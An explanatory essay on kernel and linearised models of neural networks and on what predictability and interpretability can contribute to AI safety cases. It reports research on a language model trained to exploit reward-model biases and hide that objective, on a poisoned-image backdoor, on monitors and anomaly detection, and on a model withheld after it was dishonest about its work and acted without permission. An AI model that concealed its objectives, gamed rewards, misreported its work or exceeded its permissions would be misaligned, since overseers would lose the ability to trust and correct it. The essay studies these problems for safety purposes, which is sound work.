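A network's linearisation is sometimes more accurate than the network itself. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of an eigenfunction of a network's starting kernel. For the 400th eigenfunction, the linearisation reached 92.8 per cent accuracy and the network, a ResNet18, reached 64.7 per cent. This task favours the linearisation because the labels come from its own kernel. But the networks did much better on another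 set of tasks also chosen to suit the linear models, so a good match with the starting kernel doesn't determine which model will be more accurate.

The same tasks were harder for both kinds of model, and both lost accuracy as the target's eigenvalue fell. An engineer could therefore use the starting kernel to rank tasks by difficulty, even where it estimates the network's accuracy poorly.

These are old experiments on small image networks. But on ordinary image labels, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the networks' advantage appeared mostly with larger training sets, which agrees with the exponents above. Networks now in use learn from far more data, so their starting kernels are unlikely to describe them any better.

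### The kernel at the end of training

Training aligns the kernel more closely with the labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the share of the training labels' power in the kernel's 50 leading eigenvectors grew substantially during training. This alignment usually helps, but the kernel can also pick up the network's mistakes. In the task with the 400th eigenfunction, the network scored 64.7 per cent. A linear model scored 92.8 per cent with the starting kernel, but 57.8 per cent with the kernel from the end of training.

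Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree about individual inputs, so Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared networks with kernel models input by input. From each trained network they computed a simplified empirical NTK, which sums the gradient similarities across classes and rescales the total so that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. They then fitted a linear model on these similarities, using the original training labels, to serve as a stand-in, or surrogate, for the network.

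They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how similarly the two models ranked the test inputs by the probability each gave to the correct class.

| Network | Dataset | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, two classes | +0.03 | 0.71 |
| Small convolutional | MNIST, two classes | −0.2 | 0.86 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10, two classes | −2.1 | 0.71 |
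| Small convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, two classes | −2.2 | 0.88 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | −0.28 | 0.78 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | 0.79 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | 0.70 |
| BERT-base | CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | −0.1 | 0.78 |

A correlation of 0.70 means that the models order about 85 per cent of input pairs the same way, and 0.88 means about 94 per cent. The surrogates are therefore good approximations, but they reverse the order of the other 6 to 15 per cent.

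Computing the kernel took 389 hours on one graphics processor for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT-base. Engel and colleagues cut this to about 67 and 22 minutes, respectively, by projecting the gradients onto 10,240 random directions, which roughly preserves their inner products. The correlation fell only from 0.776 to 0.737 for ResNet18, and from 0.809 to 0.800 in the matching comparison for BERT-base. An even faster version took 7.4 minutes for ResNet18, but its correlation was only 0.407.

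A surrogate splits each output into contributions from the training examples, so it could provide the kind of list discussed in an earlier section. Engel and colleagues never saw a few examples dominate the total. They warn that showing people only the images with the largest contributions can mislead them, because the decision depends on the bulk of the training set.

### Why a kernel taken after training is not fixed

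An engineer can freeze the kernel after training, but the labels helped produce that kernel, so the label weights still depend on the labels, as the first section noted.

The one-weight model w²x from the discussion of Domingos illustrates this. With one training example at x = 1, training on a label of 4 gave a tangent kernel of 16, and training on a label of 9 gave one of 36. If we use these kernels in kernel ridge regression with a ridge of 4, the label's weight is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 for the label of 4 and 36/(36 + 4) = 0.9 for the label of 9, so the predictions are 3.2 and 8.1. Someone who changed the label from 4 to 9 but kept the weight of 0.8 would expect 7.2 instead of 8.1. With the starting kernel of 4, the weight is 0.5 for both labels.

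With a frozen kernel, the certificates that count label flips cover only an attacker who changes the labels after the engineer has computed the kernel. A real attacker would change them before the network was trained, which would give the network a different kernel. Lin's finding that training on modular addition adds new patterns to the empirical NTK is another example of the kernel depending on what the network is trained on.

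There may be no natural point at which to freeze the kernel. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on between 1,000 and about a million images and used each to fit just 500 examples. The kernels kept improving as the network's training set grew. In some settings they also improved steadily through most of a single training run.

A pretrained network's kernel doesn't depend on the labels an engineer later uses for fine-tuning, because the kernel comes from a different dataset. If fine-tuning with squared loss barely changes this kernel, the output is again nearly linear in the new labels.

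### Fine-tuning language models

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. In most of their experiments, the model did the task by filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for instance, it chose between "great" and "terrible" after "It was".

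On 12 of the 14 tasks, a kernel method using the pretrained model's gradients reached at least 90 per cent of the performance of fine-tuning. With 64 examples per label, it scored 89.2 per cent on one set of film reviews, compared with 89.7 per cent for fine-tuning. On TREC, where the model classifies questions by type, the kernel method scored 77.8 per cent and fine-tuning 93.2 per cent. Without the prompt, the gap between the two methods grew from about 3 points to as much as 16 on some tasks.

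A kernel method can do well on a task even if fine-tuning doesn't work like one. So Malladi and colleagues also linearised the model at its pretrained weights and measured how well the linear version performed at the fine-tuned weights. They also compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning consistently passed all their tests on only eight of the 14 tasks. On one task, sorting news by topic, the kernel method did well, but fine-tuning with Adam did not stay close to linear, apparently because the best results came from a larger learning rate.

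The tests were also lenient. A linearisation passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, a linearisation with 75 per cent accuracy would pass. The researchers acknowledge that they set these thresholds by hand, and they urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model already nearly solves it and needs only a small change. They proved that fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime if the model's remaining error on the task goes to zero as the model gets wider. They also proved that low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) leaves the kernel almost unchanged if the rank is high enough, because it acts like a random projection of the gradients. They say this explains LoRA's success only where ordinary fine-tuning is already close to linear.

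Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to make LoRA nearly linear by penalising movement away from the pretrained weights, rather than assuming that it already was. The table shows the results for RoBERTa-base on two tasks. A divergence of zero would mean that the model and its linearisation gave identical probabilities.

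| Penalty | Divergence, CoLA | Accuracy, CoLA | Divergence, film reviews | Accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 79.7% | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 10 | 0.138 | 79.6% | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.106 | 74.6% | 0.320 | 89.3% |

A moderate penalty brought the two models closer with almost no loss of accuracy. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by two to five points and still left a clear difference between the models. Weak penalties did not help reliably. On the film reviews, a penalty of 0.1 gave a divergence of 0.578, slightly more than with no penalty.

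Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also computed the pretrained kernel on only 32 examples and measured its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small ridge. In one set-up with four tasks, the lower a task's ratio, the higher its accuracy after fine-tuning. The ratio was less useful for choosing which layers to train. On CoLA, it ranged from 2,320 to 11,618 across four choices of layers, but accuracy stayed between 73.2 and 73.4 per cent.

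### Larger models and larger steps

Published measurements on larger models mostly cover small changes to the weights. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports linear approximation errors of about 0.0007 to 0.018 on two simple tasks, for four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The errors were smaller for the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models than for the other two. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) covers six models with LoRA and other adapters, but tests the approximation only where the weights have moved by 0.05 to 0.25 per cent of their overall size.

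The approximation becomes inaccurate when steps are large or training is long. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026), researchers made single updates to Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and used the gradients to predict the change in its output. The predictions were accurate up to a step size of 0.01 but failed at 0.1. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses an approximation that includes curvature as well as slope to predict how much fine-tuning will harm a model's performance on its pretraining data. Even this approximation usually overestimated the loss, and it became less accurate with higher learning rates and more training text.

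*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives a proof that the kernel stays stable when a pretrained transformer is wide enough. An engineer can't use the proof to determine whether a particular model is wide enough, and would have to compare the fine-tuned model with its linearisation at the learning rate and training length actually used.

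### What a close surrogate proves about the network

A network and its surrogate can make opposite decisions even when their rank correlation is perfect. Suppose the network gives three images probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for the correct one of two classes, and the surrogate gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The rankings are identical, but the network classifies all three images correctly and the surrogate none. Engel and colleagues' surrogates had nearly the same accuracy as their networks, so nothing this extreme happened, but the correlation alone doesn't rule it out.

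A worst-case guarantee for the network needs a limit on how far its output can differ from the surrogate's. In the earlier example of seven labels, the surrogate's output was 0.70, and the most harmful single flip lowered it to 0.10. If the network's output is always within 0.05 of the surrogate's, no single flip can change the network's decision either. But if the difference can reach 0.2, the network's output after the flip could be −0.10, and the certificate doesn't apply to the network. The limit must also hold when the network is retrained on each possible set of flipped labels, which can't be established by comparing two finished models on test data.

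Attackers also look for unusual inputs, where the surrogate may match the network less closely. Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images to a single target class, and trained a network on the full set. The surrogate's correlation with the network was 0.643 on normal test images and 0.569 on images with the square. A score for how often the two models made the same mistake fell from 0.44 to 0.12.

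The same kernel was still very good at tracing the attack. The researchers flagged a test image if at least three of the five most similar training images had been tampered with. This caught every image with a yellow square, and 99.99 per cent of the flagged images had one. The researchers knew which training images had been tampered with, which an investigator usually wouldn't. But an investigator can check the images that a surrogate identifies as suspect by removing them and retraining the network, so the surrogate doesn't have to be right every time.

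Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a fine-tuned model's outputs on the training inputs can differ from those of its linearisation. The bound assumes squared loss and grows with the length of training. Their experiments used a different loss and optimiser from those in the proof. The infinite-width certificates have a similar gap between theory and practice, since they are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which cannot be built.

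An engineer who needs the guarantee could instead deploy the linear model, fitted with squared loss on the pretrained network's gradients. The certificate would then apply to the system in use, but only for attacks on the fine-tuning labels, not on the pretraining data. The results of Malladi and colleagues suggest that accuracy could fall by about half a point on film reviews and 15 points on question types.

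## Which notion of interpretability do different safety tasks need?

Giving up 15 points of accuracy for a certificate against label flipping is worthwhile only if an engineer needs to rule out label flipping. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out what they need to know about a system in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

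A safety case for an AI model could draw on five kinds of work, and predictability helps more with some of them than with others.

| Task | Is predictability enough? | What legibility adds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting average performance | Yes, for a known mix of inputs | Little |
| Bounding worst-case behaviour | Yes, once someone has formally defined the bad outcome | A definition people can check, and sometimes a shorter proof |
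| Finding a hidden objective | Not so far | A way to recognise what the search turns up |
| Correcting a fault | For checking a correction, and sometimes for finding one | A guess about the cause |
| Overseeing or contesting a decision | For warnings and for checking facts | Reasons that a person can dispute |

### Forecasting average performance

An engineer can use the learning-curve equations to forecast a kernel model's average error without knowing what any eigenfunction looks like. Language model developers forecast more crudely, by extrapolating the smooth decline in average error as models and datasets grow, and they don't need to interpret any features either.

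In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want to build a general theory out of such results. The colleagues include Jacot, who helped introduce the NTK, and Karkada and Turnbull, who worked on the learning-curve forecasts. They call the theory learning mechanics because it would describe how training moves a network through its parameter space, much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. Their examples include kernel regression, as a setting that theorists can solve exactly, and the lazy regime, as a simplifying limit. They also point to empirical laws, progress in understanding training settings such as the learning rate, and patterns that recur across different networks.

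The theory would predict averages and other coarse statistics, and its proponents prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds. They say the obstacle to understanding deep learning is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. When they praise the field's "transparency in their governing equations", they mean something close to Lipton's algorithmic transparency. A person could have the theory, the recordings and the equations and still not know why a network gave a particular answer.

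Simon and colleagues leave that question mostly to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can name. They compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and expect the two fields to help each other. A theory of training might explain how networks come to have the parts that interpretability researchers find, and might give regulators a clear description of the technology.

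The forum post *Quick Paper Review* is more doubtful. The reviewer thinks the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. The main practical success so far is a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate and starting weights as networks get larger, which the reviewer says engineers could have found by experiment or with toy models. The reviewer also sees no hope that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithms inside a particular network, let alone serve as a rigorous auditing tool.

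A commenter replied that the theory's failure to connect with the largest language models is informative, because what sophisticated theories of training leave unexplained about them may come from the data. The reviewer answered that toy models of how networks pack many features into few neurons had been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them.

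The reviewer's complaint about auditing matters less if the task is only to forecast an average. An engineer who wants to know how much 90,000 more images would reduce the error doesn't need to know the network's algorithm. A more serious limitation is that the average an engineer can forecast may not be the one they care about. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, points out that researchers can predict a model's overall loss from its size and data much more easily than its performance on any particular capability.

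Average error also hides rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one request in a million. A test on 10,000 random requests has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a case, and the behaviour barely changes the average error. If people send the model 100 million requests, we should expect about 100 dangerous responses.

### Bounding the worst case

A person can check a label-flipping certificate by sorting a list of numbers, without knowing what the model's features mean. They do have to understand the claim, which here is that no set of 50 label changes can reverse the decision.

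*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

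For example, a specification might forbid a robot arm from pressing on a person with more than 50 newtons of force. The world model would describe how motor commands and people's movements produce forces. The arm's controller could be a network that nobody can read, as long as the verifier proves that the force stays below the limit. But if the world model only covers people moving at up to two metres a second, the proof doesn't apply to someone who runs into the arm at four. People therefore have to be able to read the world model and the specification, even if they never look inside the controller.

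Writing the specification can be difficult even before any mathematics starts. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If they draw it too tightly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for risks they can't control. They also state the conditions under which the system will operate, and usually consider only its intended use. Long argues that applying these steps to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about what agents are. The boundary is fairly clear for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but not for a program that can write other programs and run them on other people's computers.

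Kernel error bounds face a simpler version of this problem, because engineers rarely know a valid limit on the true function's norm.

### How understanding can shorten a proof

A proof about a model can also be too long to carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a network helps shorten such proofs. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy.

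There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest proof is to run the model on every list and count the right answers. This requires no understanding of the model, but each extra number in the list makes the proof 64 times longer.

The transformers had learned to attend mostly to the largest number and copy whatever the attention selects. Someone who knows this can group the lists and check only the worst list in each group, because if the model gets that one right, it gets the rest right. For a given largest number and a given last number, which affects where the attention goes, the proof only has to consider how badly each smaller number could interfere with the output. There are only about 64³, or 262,144, combinations of largest, last and interfering number, though the proof also has to consider how many times the interfering number appears.

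Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and strategies based on a more faithful account of it gave tighter limits. This is evidence for a practical connection between legibility and guarantees. The researchers needed to understand the mechanism to look for a short proof, although readers of the finished proof don't.

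The task was unusually favourable, because "output the largest number" is already a formal specification and the algorithm is simple. Even so, the researchers encountered what they call compounding structureless errors. The model's weights differ slightly from the ideal copying mechanism, and these differences follow no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose 100 of them can each change the output by up to 0.01. A proof has to cover the case where all the changes have the same sign and add up to 1, even though the typical total is only about 0.1 if the signs are independent.

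### Explanations that nobody has to understand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants formal explanations that can use this independence. Each explanation would be a mathematical object that a computer can check and use, and it could be as large as the network it explains. In *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* (2024), Jacob Hilton of ARC describes the aim as a counterpart to mechanistic interpretability that replaces human understanding with a formal standard.

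*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the underlying idea. We estimate the average of a product by multiplying the averages, unless someone gives a reason to think the two quantities are related. For example, if each of two monitors misses one bad action in 1,000, the default estimate is that both miss the same action one time in a million. If someone then points out that one bad action in 10,000 uses a file format that neither monitor can open, the estimate rises to about one in 10,000. Unlike a proof, such an argument can turn out to be wrong when someone adds a new consideration.

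It is hard to find a rule that accepts good arguments of this kind and ensures that a selection of bad ones can't distort its results. Christiano and colleagues listed the properties such a rule should have and found that no existing candidate had them all.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the related practical problem of estimating how often a small transformer produces a particular output that is too rare for random testing to find. One method searches for inputs that lead to the output and corrects for the bias this introduces. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates. Both beat random sampling, and neither requires a person to interpret the internals. But the search did better than the extrapolation, so the experiment gives only weak support for the idea that a formal account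 of a model's workings will be the best way to estimate rare risks.

ARC's approach could make a fixed-kernel model easier to analyse, because the model's random features are independent draws from a known distribution. This kind of mathematical understanding may be enough for questions about averages and rare outputs.

### Deception has no formula yet

The strongest argument for legibility is that some harms can't yet be formally specified. Verification requires a formal statement of what must not happen. Engineers can write one for a limit on force or on the number of flipped labels, but not yet for all the forms of deception that people care about. People first recognise deception in their own terms and may formalise parts of it later.

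OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates this. According to press reports that thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Honesty and permission are ordinary human concepts that did not come from a theory of training.

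However, OpenAI's researchers applied these concepts to the model's behaviour, not to its features. The argument so far shows only that people must be able to describe the harm, not that they must be able to read the model's internals.

That further step depends on cases where behaviour is not enough. Hoogland points out that two models can behave identically on the training data but differently in use. For example, one might be honest in general, and the other only where lies would be noticed. He says interpretability should at least be able to tell these two apart. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's methods as fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. It discusses models' awareness of being tested as a problem for the fixed tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good score is weak evidence of how it will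 behave in other situations.

Defenders of predictability can narrow the search for deception without defining it, by detecting departures from something they trust, such as a reference model. But they still need the concept of deception to tell which departures are deceptive. Suppose a company sends the same million requests to a new model and an older one it trusts, and the answers differ substantially for 2 per cent of them. If 20 of the new model's answers are deceptive, they are all among these 20,000 differences. The company now has only a fiftieth as many answers to check, but 999 of every 1,000 are harmless, and someone still has to separate them from the deceptive ones.

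An auditor could also use a fixed-kernel model as a reference for an ordinary network, since engineers can calculate how the fixed-kernel model responds to any change in the labels. But ordinary networks soon outperform the fixed-kernel models that describe their starting weights, so most differences between the two would come from useful feature learning. The auditor would again have to sort harmful differences from improvements.

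ARC proposes looking for unusual causes instead of unusual answers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano considers an AI system that guards a diamond, with a camera watching the vault. Normally, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If someone puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the camera's image looks the same but has a different cause. A detector with a formal explanation of the normal cause could flag the image because that explanation no longer accounts for it, even though nobody had defined tampering.

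This answers the argument for legibility better than a reference model does, because it could catch a deceptive answer that looks normal. It still needs a set of cases in which we trust the system. If a photograph was already in front of the camera in those cases, the detector would treat it as normal. The detector would also have to ignore harmless new causes, such as a change of lighting. And it depends on formal explanations that ARC is still trying to define, so it suggests that legibility might not be necessary in principle, but an auditor cannot currently use it as a substitute.

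### Audits for a hidden objective

Researchers can test which kinds of access help by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, which score answers during training, by exploiting errors in their scoring.

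To create this objective, the researchers trained the model on documents they had written about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to avoid revealing the objective when asked. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, which suggests it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was trained to perform.

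Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find it.

The successful teams' methods included prompts designed to get around the model's training, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at a time. People can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

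This is evidence that auditors benefit from material they can read. The documents about reward model biases were in English, so a team that found them could understand them immediately. But the result doesn't show that auditors need to understand a network as a whole, and four teams are too few to separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. An accidental objective might also leave no documents that describe it, as in subliminal learning, where an auditor with all the training data would see only numbers.

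Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent found this model's hidden objective in 13 per cent of its investigations. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, which the models don't disclose when asked. An AI investigator tried to find each behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools that looked inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only used prompts and answers, especially when other models generated a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the investigator,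 which suggests that producing evidence about a model is easier than using that evidence.

These results weaken the case that finding hidden behaviour requires readable internals. They also support the worry about the 2025 audit, because models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. In all these tests, though, someone had planted the behaviour and could check the investigator's answer. An auditor of a real model has no known answer to check against, and has to recognise the problem in terms people can understand.

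There is also a limit in principle to what inspecting a fixed-kernel model can reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, full access to a random-feature model need not reveal a hidden behaviour.

### Correcting a fault

If the fault is a wrong label, predictability is enough, because we can use the label's weight to calculate how correcting it would change the model's predictions. Many faults are less obvious, such as every 3 in the training images being on yellow paper.

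Suppose a model has a shape feature s, which is 1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8, and a colour feature c, which is 2 for yellow paper and −2 for white. In training, all the 3s are on yellow paper and all the 8s are on white. If the 3s are labelled 1 and the 8s −1, and there is no ridge penalty, the smallest weights that fit the data are 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for colour. An 8 on yellow paper then scores −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the model classifies it as a 3.

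An engineer who understands that colour is the problem will collect some 8s on yellow paper. Adding just one, correctly labelled, changes the weights to 1 for shape and 0 for colour, and the fault disappears. If the features were unreadable mixtures of shape and colour, the engineer couldn't see the problem in the weights, but adding the same example would still fix it.

The engineer might even find the correction without knowing that the model had relied on colour. The uncertainty σ(x), which doesn't depend on the labels, is zero for the two combinations in the training data and 1.79 for an 8 on yellow paper. A computer could use it to pick out this image as unlike the training data and ask a person to label it, and the person would only have to recognise an 8.

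This works well because there are only two features. In the digit model, each new image differs from the training images in many directions, most of which don't matter, so requesting a label each time would produce far too many requests. An engineer who suspects a particular cause can test it directly, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did when a readable table suggested that their lipstick detector relied on the eyes.

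Similar reasoning applies to removing an unwanted objective from a language model. A developer can retrain the model until it passes the tests it used to fail, but those tests alone can't show whether the objective is gone or the model now hides it better. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, training taught the model not to reveal its objective but didn't remove it. Knowing what caused the failures would let the developer test situations that the retraining didn't cover.

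OpenAI's guidelines now call for researchers to trace serious cases of misaligned behaviour to their cause in the training process, according to Bu (卜) in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The researchers are to run experiments that remove part of the training or repeat it with different samples, to see what happens when the suspected cause is missing. These experiments don't require anyone to read the features, but somebody has to suggest a cause to remove.

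### Overseeing or contesting a decision

A person who oversees a model has to notice when to intervene. In the apartment experiments, seeing the linear rule could make people less likely to correct a bad price, but a warning about the unusual layout removed this disadvantage. An overseer may benefit more from a warning than from seeing the rule, but still has to understand the apartment, because the warning doesn't include the right price.

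Someone who understands a model's inputs can contest its decision even if nothing between the inputs and the output is legible. Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, and the applicant finds that the bank recorded a debt of £12,000 instead of £2,000. The bank can correct the number and run the model again. If the result changes to approval, the challenge succeeds, even if the model uses a million random features. A computer could also search for the smallest change in income that would have led to approval.

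The applicant may instead accept the facts and object to the reason. Perhaps the model penalises people who change jobs often, and the applicant thinks this is unfair to seasonal workers. To object, they have to know that job changes counted against them, and roughly why. With a fixed-kernel model, the bank could supply an exact list of how much each of thousands of earlier borrowers contributed to the score. The applicant could check that the contributions add up, but would find it very hard to dispute the reason for the score, because the list doesn't include it.

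Nobody in the apartment experiments was contesting a decision about themselves, so those studies can't show what kind of explanation would help someone who is. Such a person still needs legibility, because they can't argue against a reason they can't follow, even if a computer has proved that the score is correct.

### What OpenAI asks a safety case to show

Oversight can also apply to a whole training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear engineering, because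 new levels of capability bring new complexity.

Under the guidelines, developers should provide evidence of how they train, contain and monitor the model. During training, they should find and repair tasks that a model can cheat on, and track whether it recognises when it is being tested. They should attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, to find ways out before a model does. Monitoring must catch known kinds of misaligned behaviour, and a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

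Much of this evidence is about predictability in a broad sense. A developer can measure how often a monitor catches known misbehaviour, or how long a sandbox resists attack, without explaining the model. Specification is again a problem, because the monitor is tested only on known kinds of misbehaviour. If it catches 99 per cent of attempts to cheat on a test, that figure does not measure how well it would catch a form of misconduct that nobody thought to include in the evaluation.

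One safeguard that depends directly on legibility is monitoring the reasoning that language models often write out before they answer. People or other models can do this without understanding the network's features, but it works only as long as the reasoning remains readable and reflects what the model is going to do. OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders during training, so that models don't learn to evade the monitoring.

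The safety case also has to persuade people who could stop the run. Bu reports that another team member must write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and that the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors are to have enough access to check the case's claims.

thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a broader objection. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous. Such cases would therefore rest on unprincipled judgements, and commercial pressure would push those judgements towards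 approval. He wants governments to slow AI development while researchers build a science of risk assessment.

Better predictions could answer part of this objection by replacing some of the judgements with forecasts and proofs. For example, a fixed-kernel component could come with an exact certificate against a stated number of label flips. The leaders would still have to judge whether label flips mattered and whether the case had left out a worse threat. A leader who can't follow the argument has no good way to decide when to use the veto.
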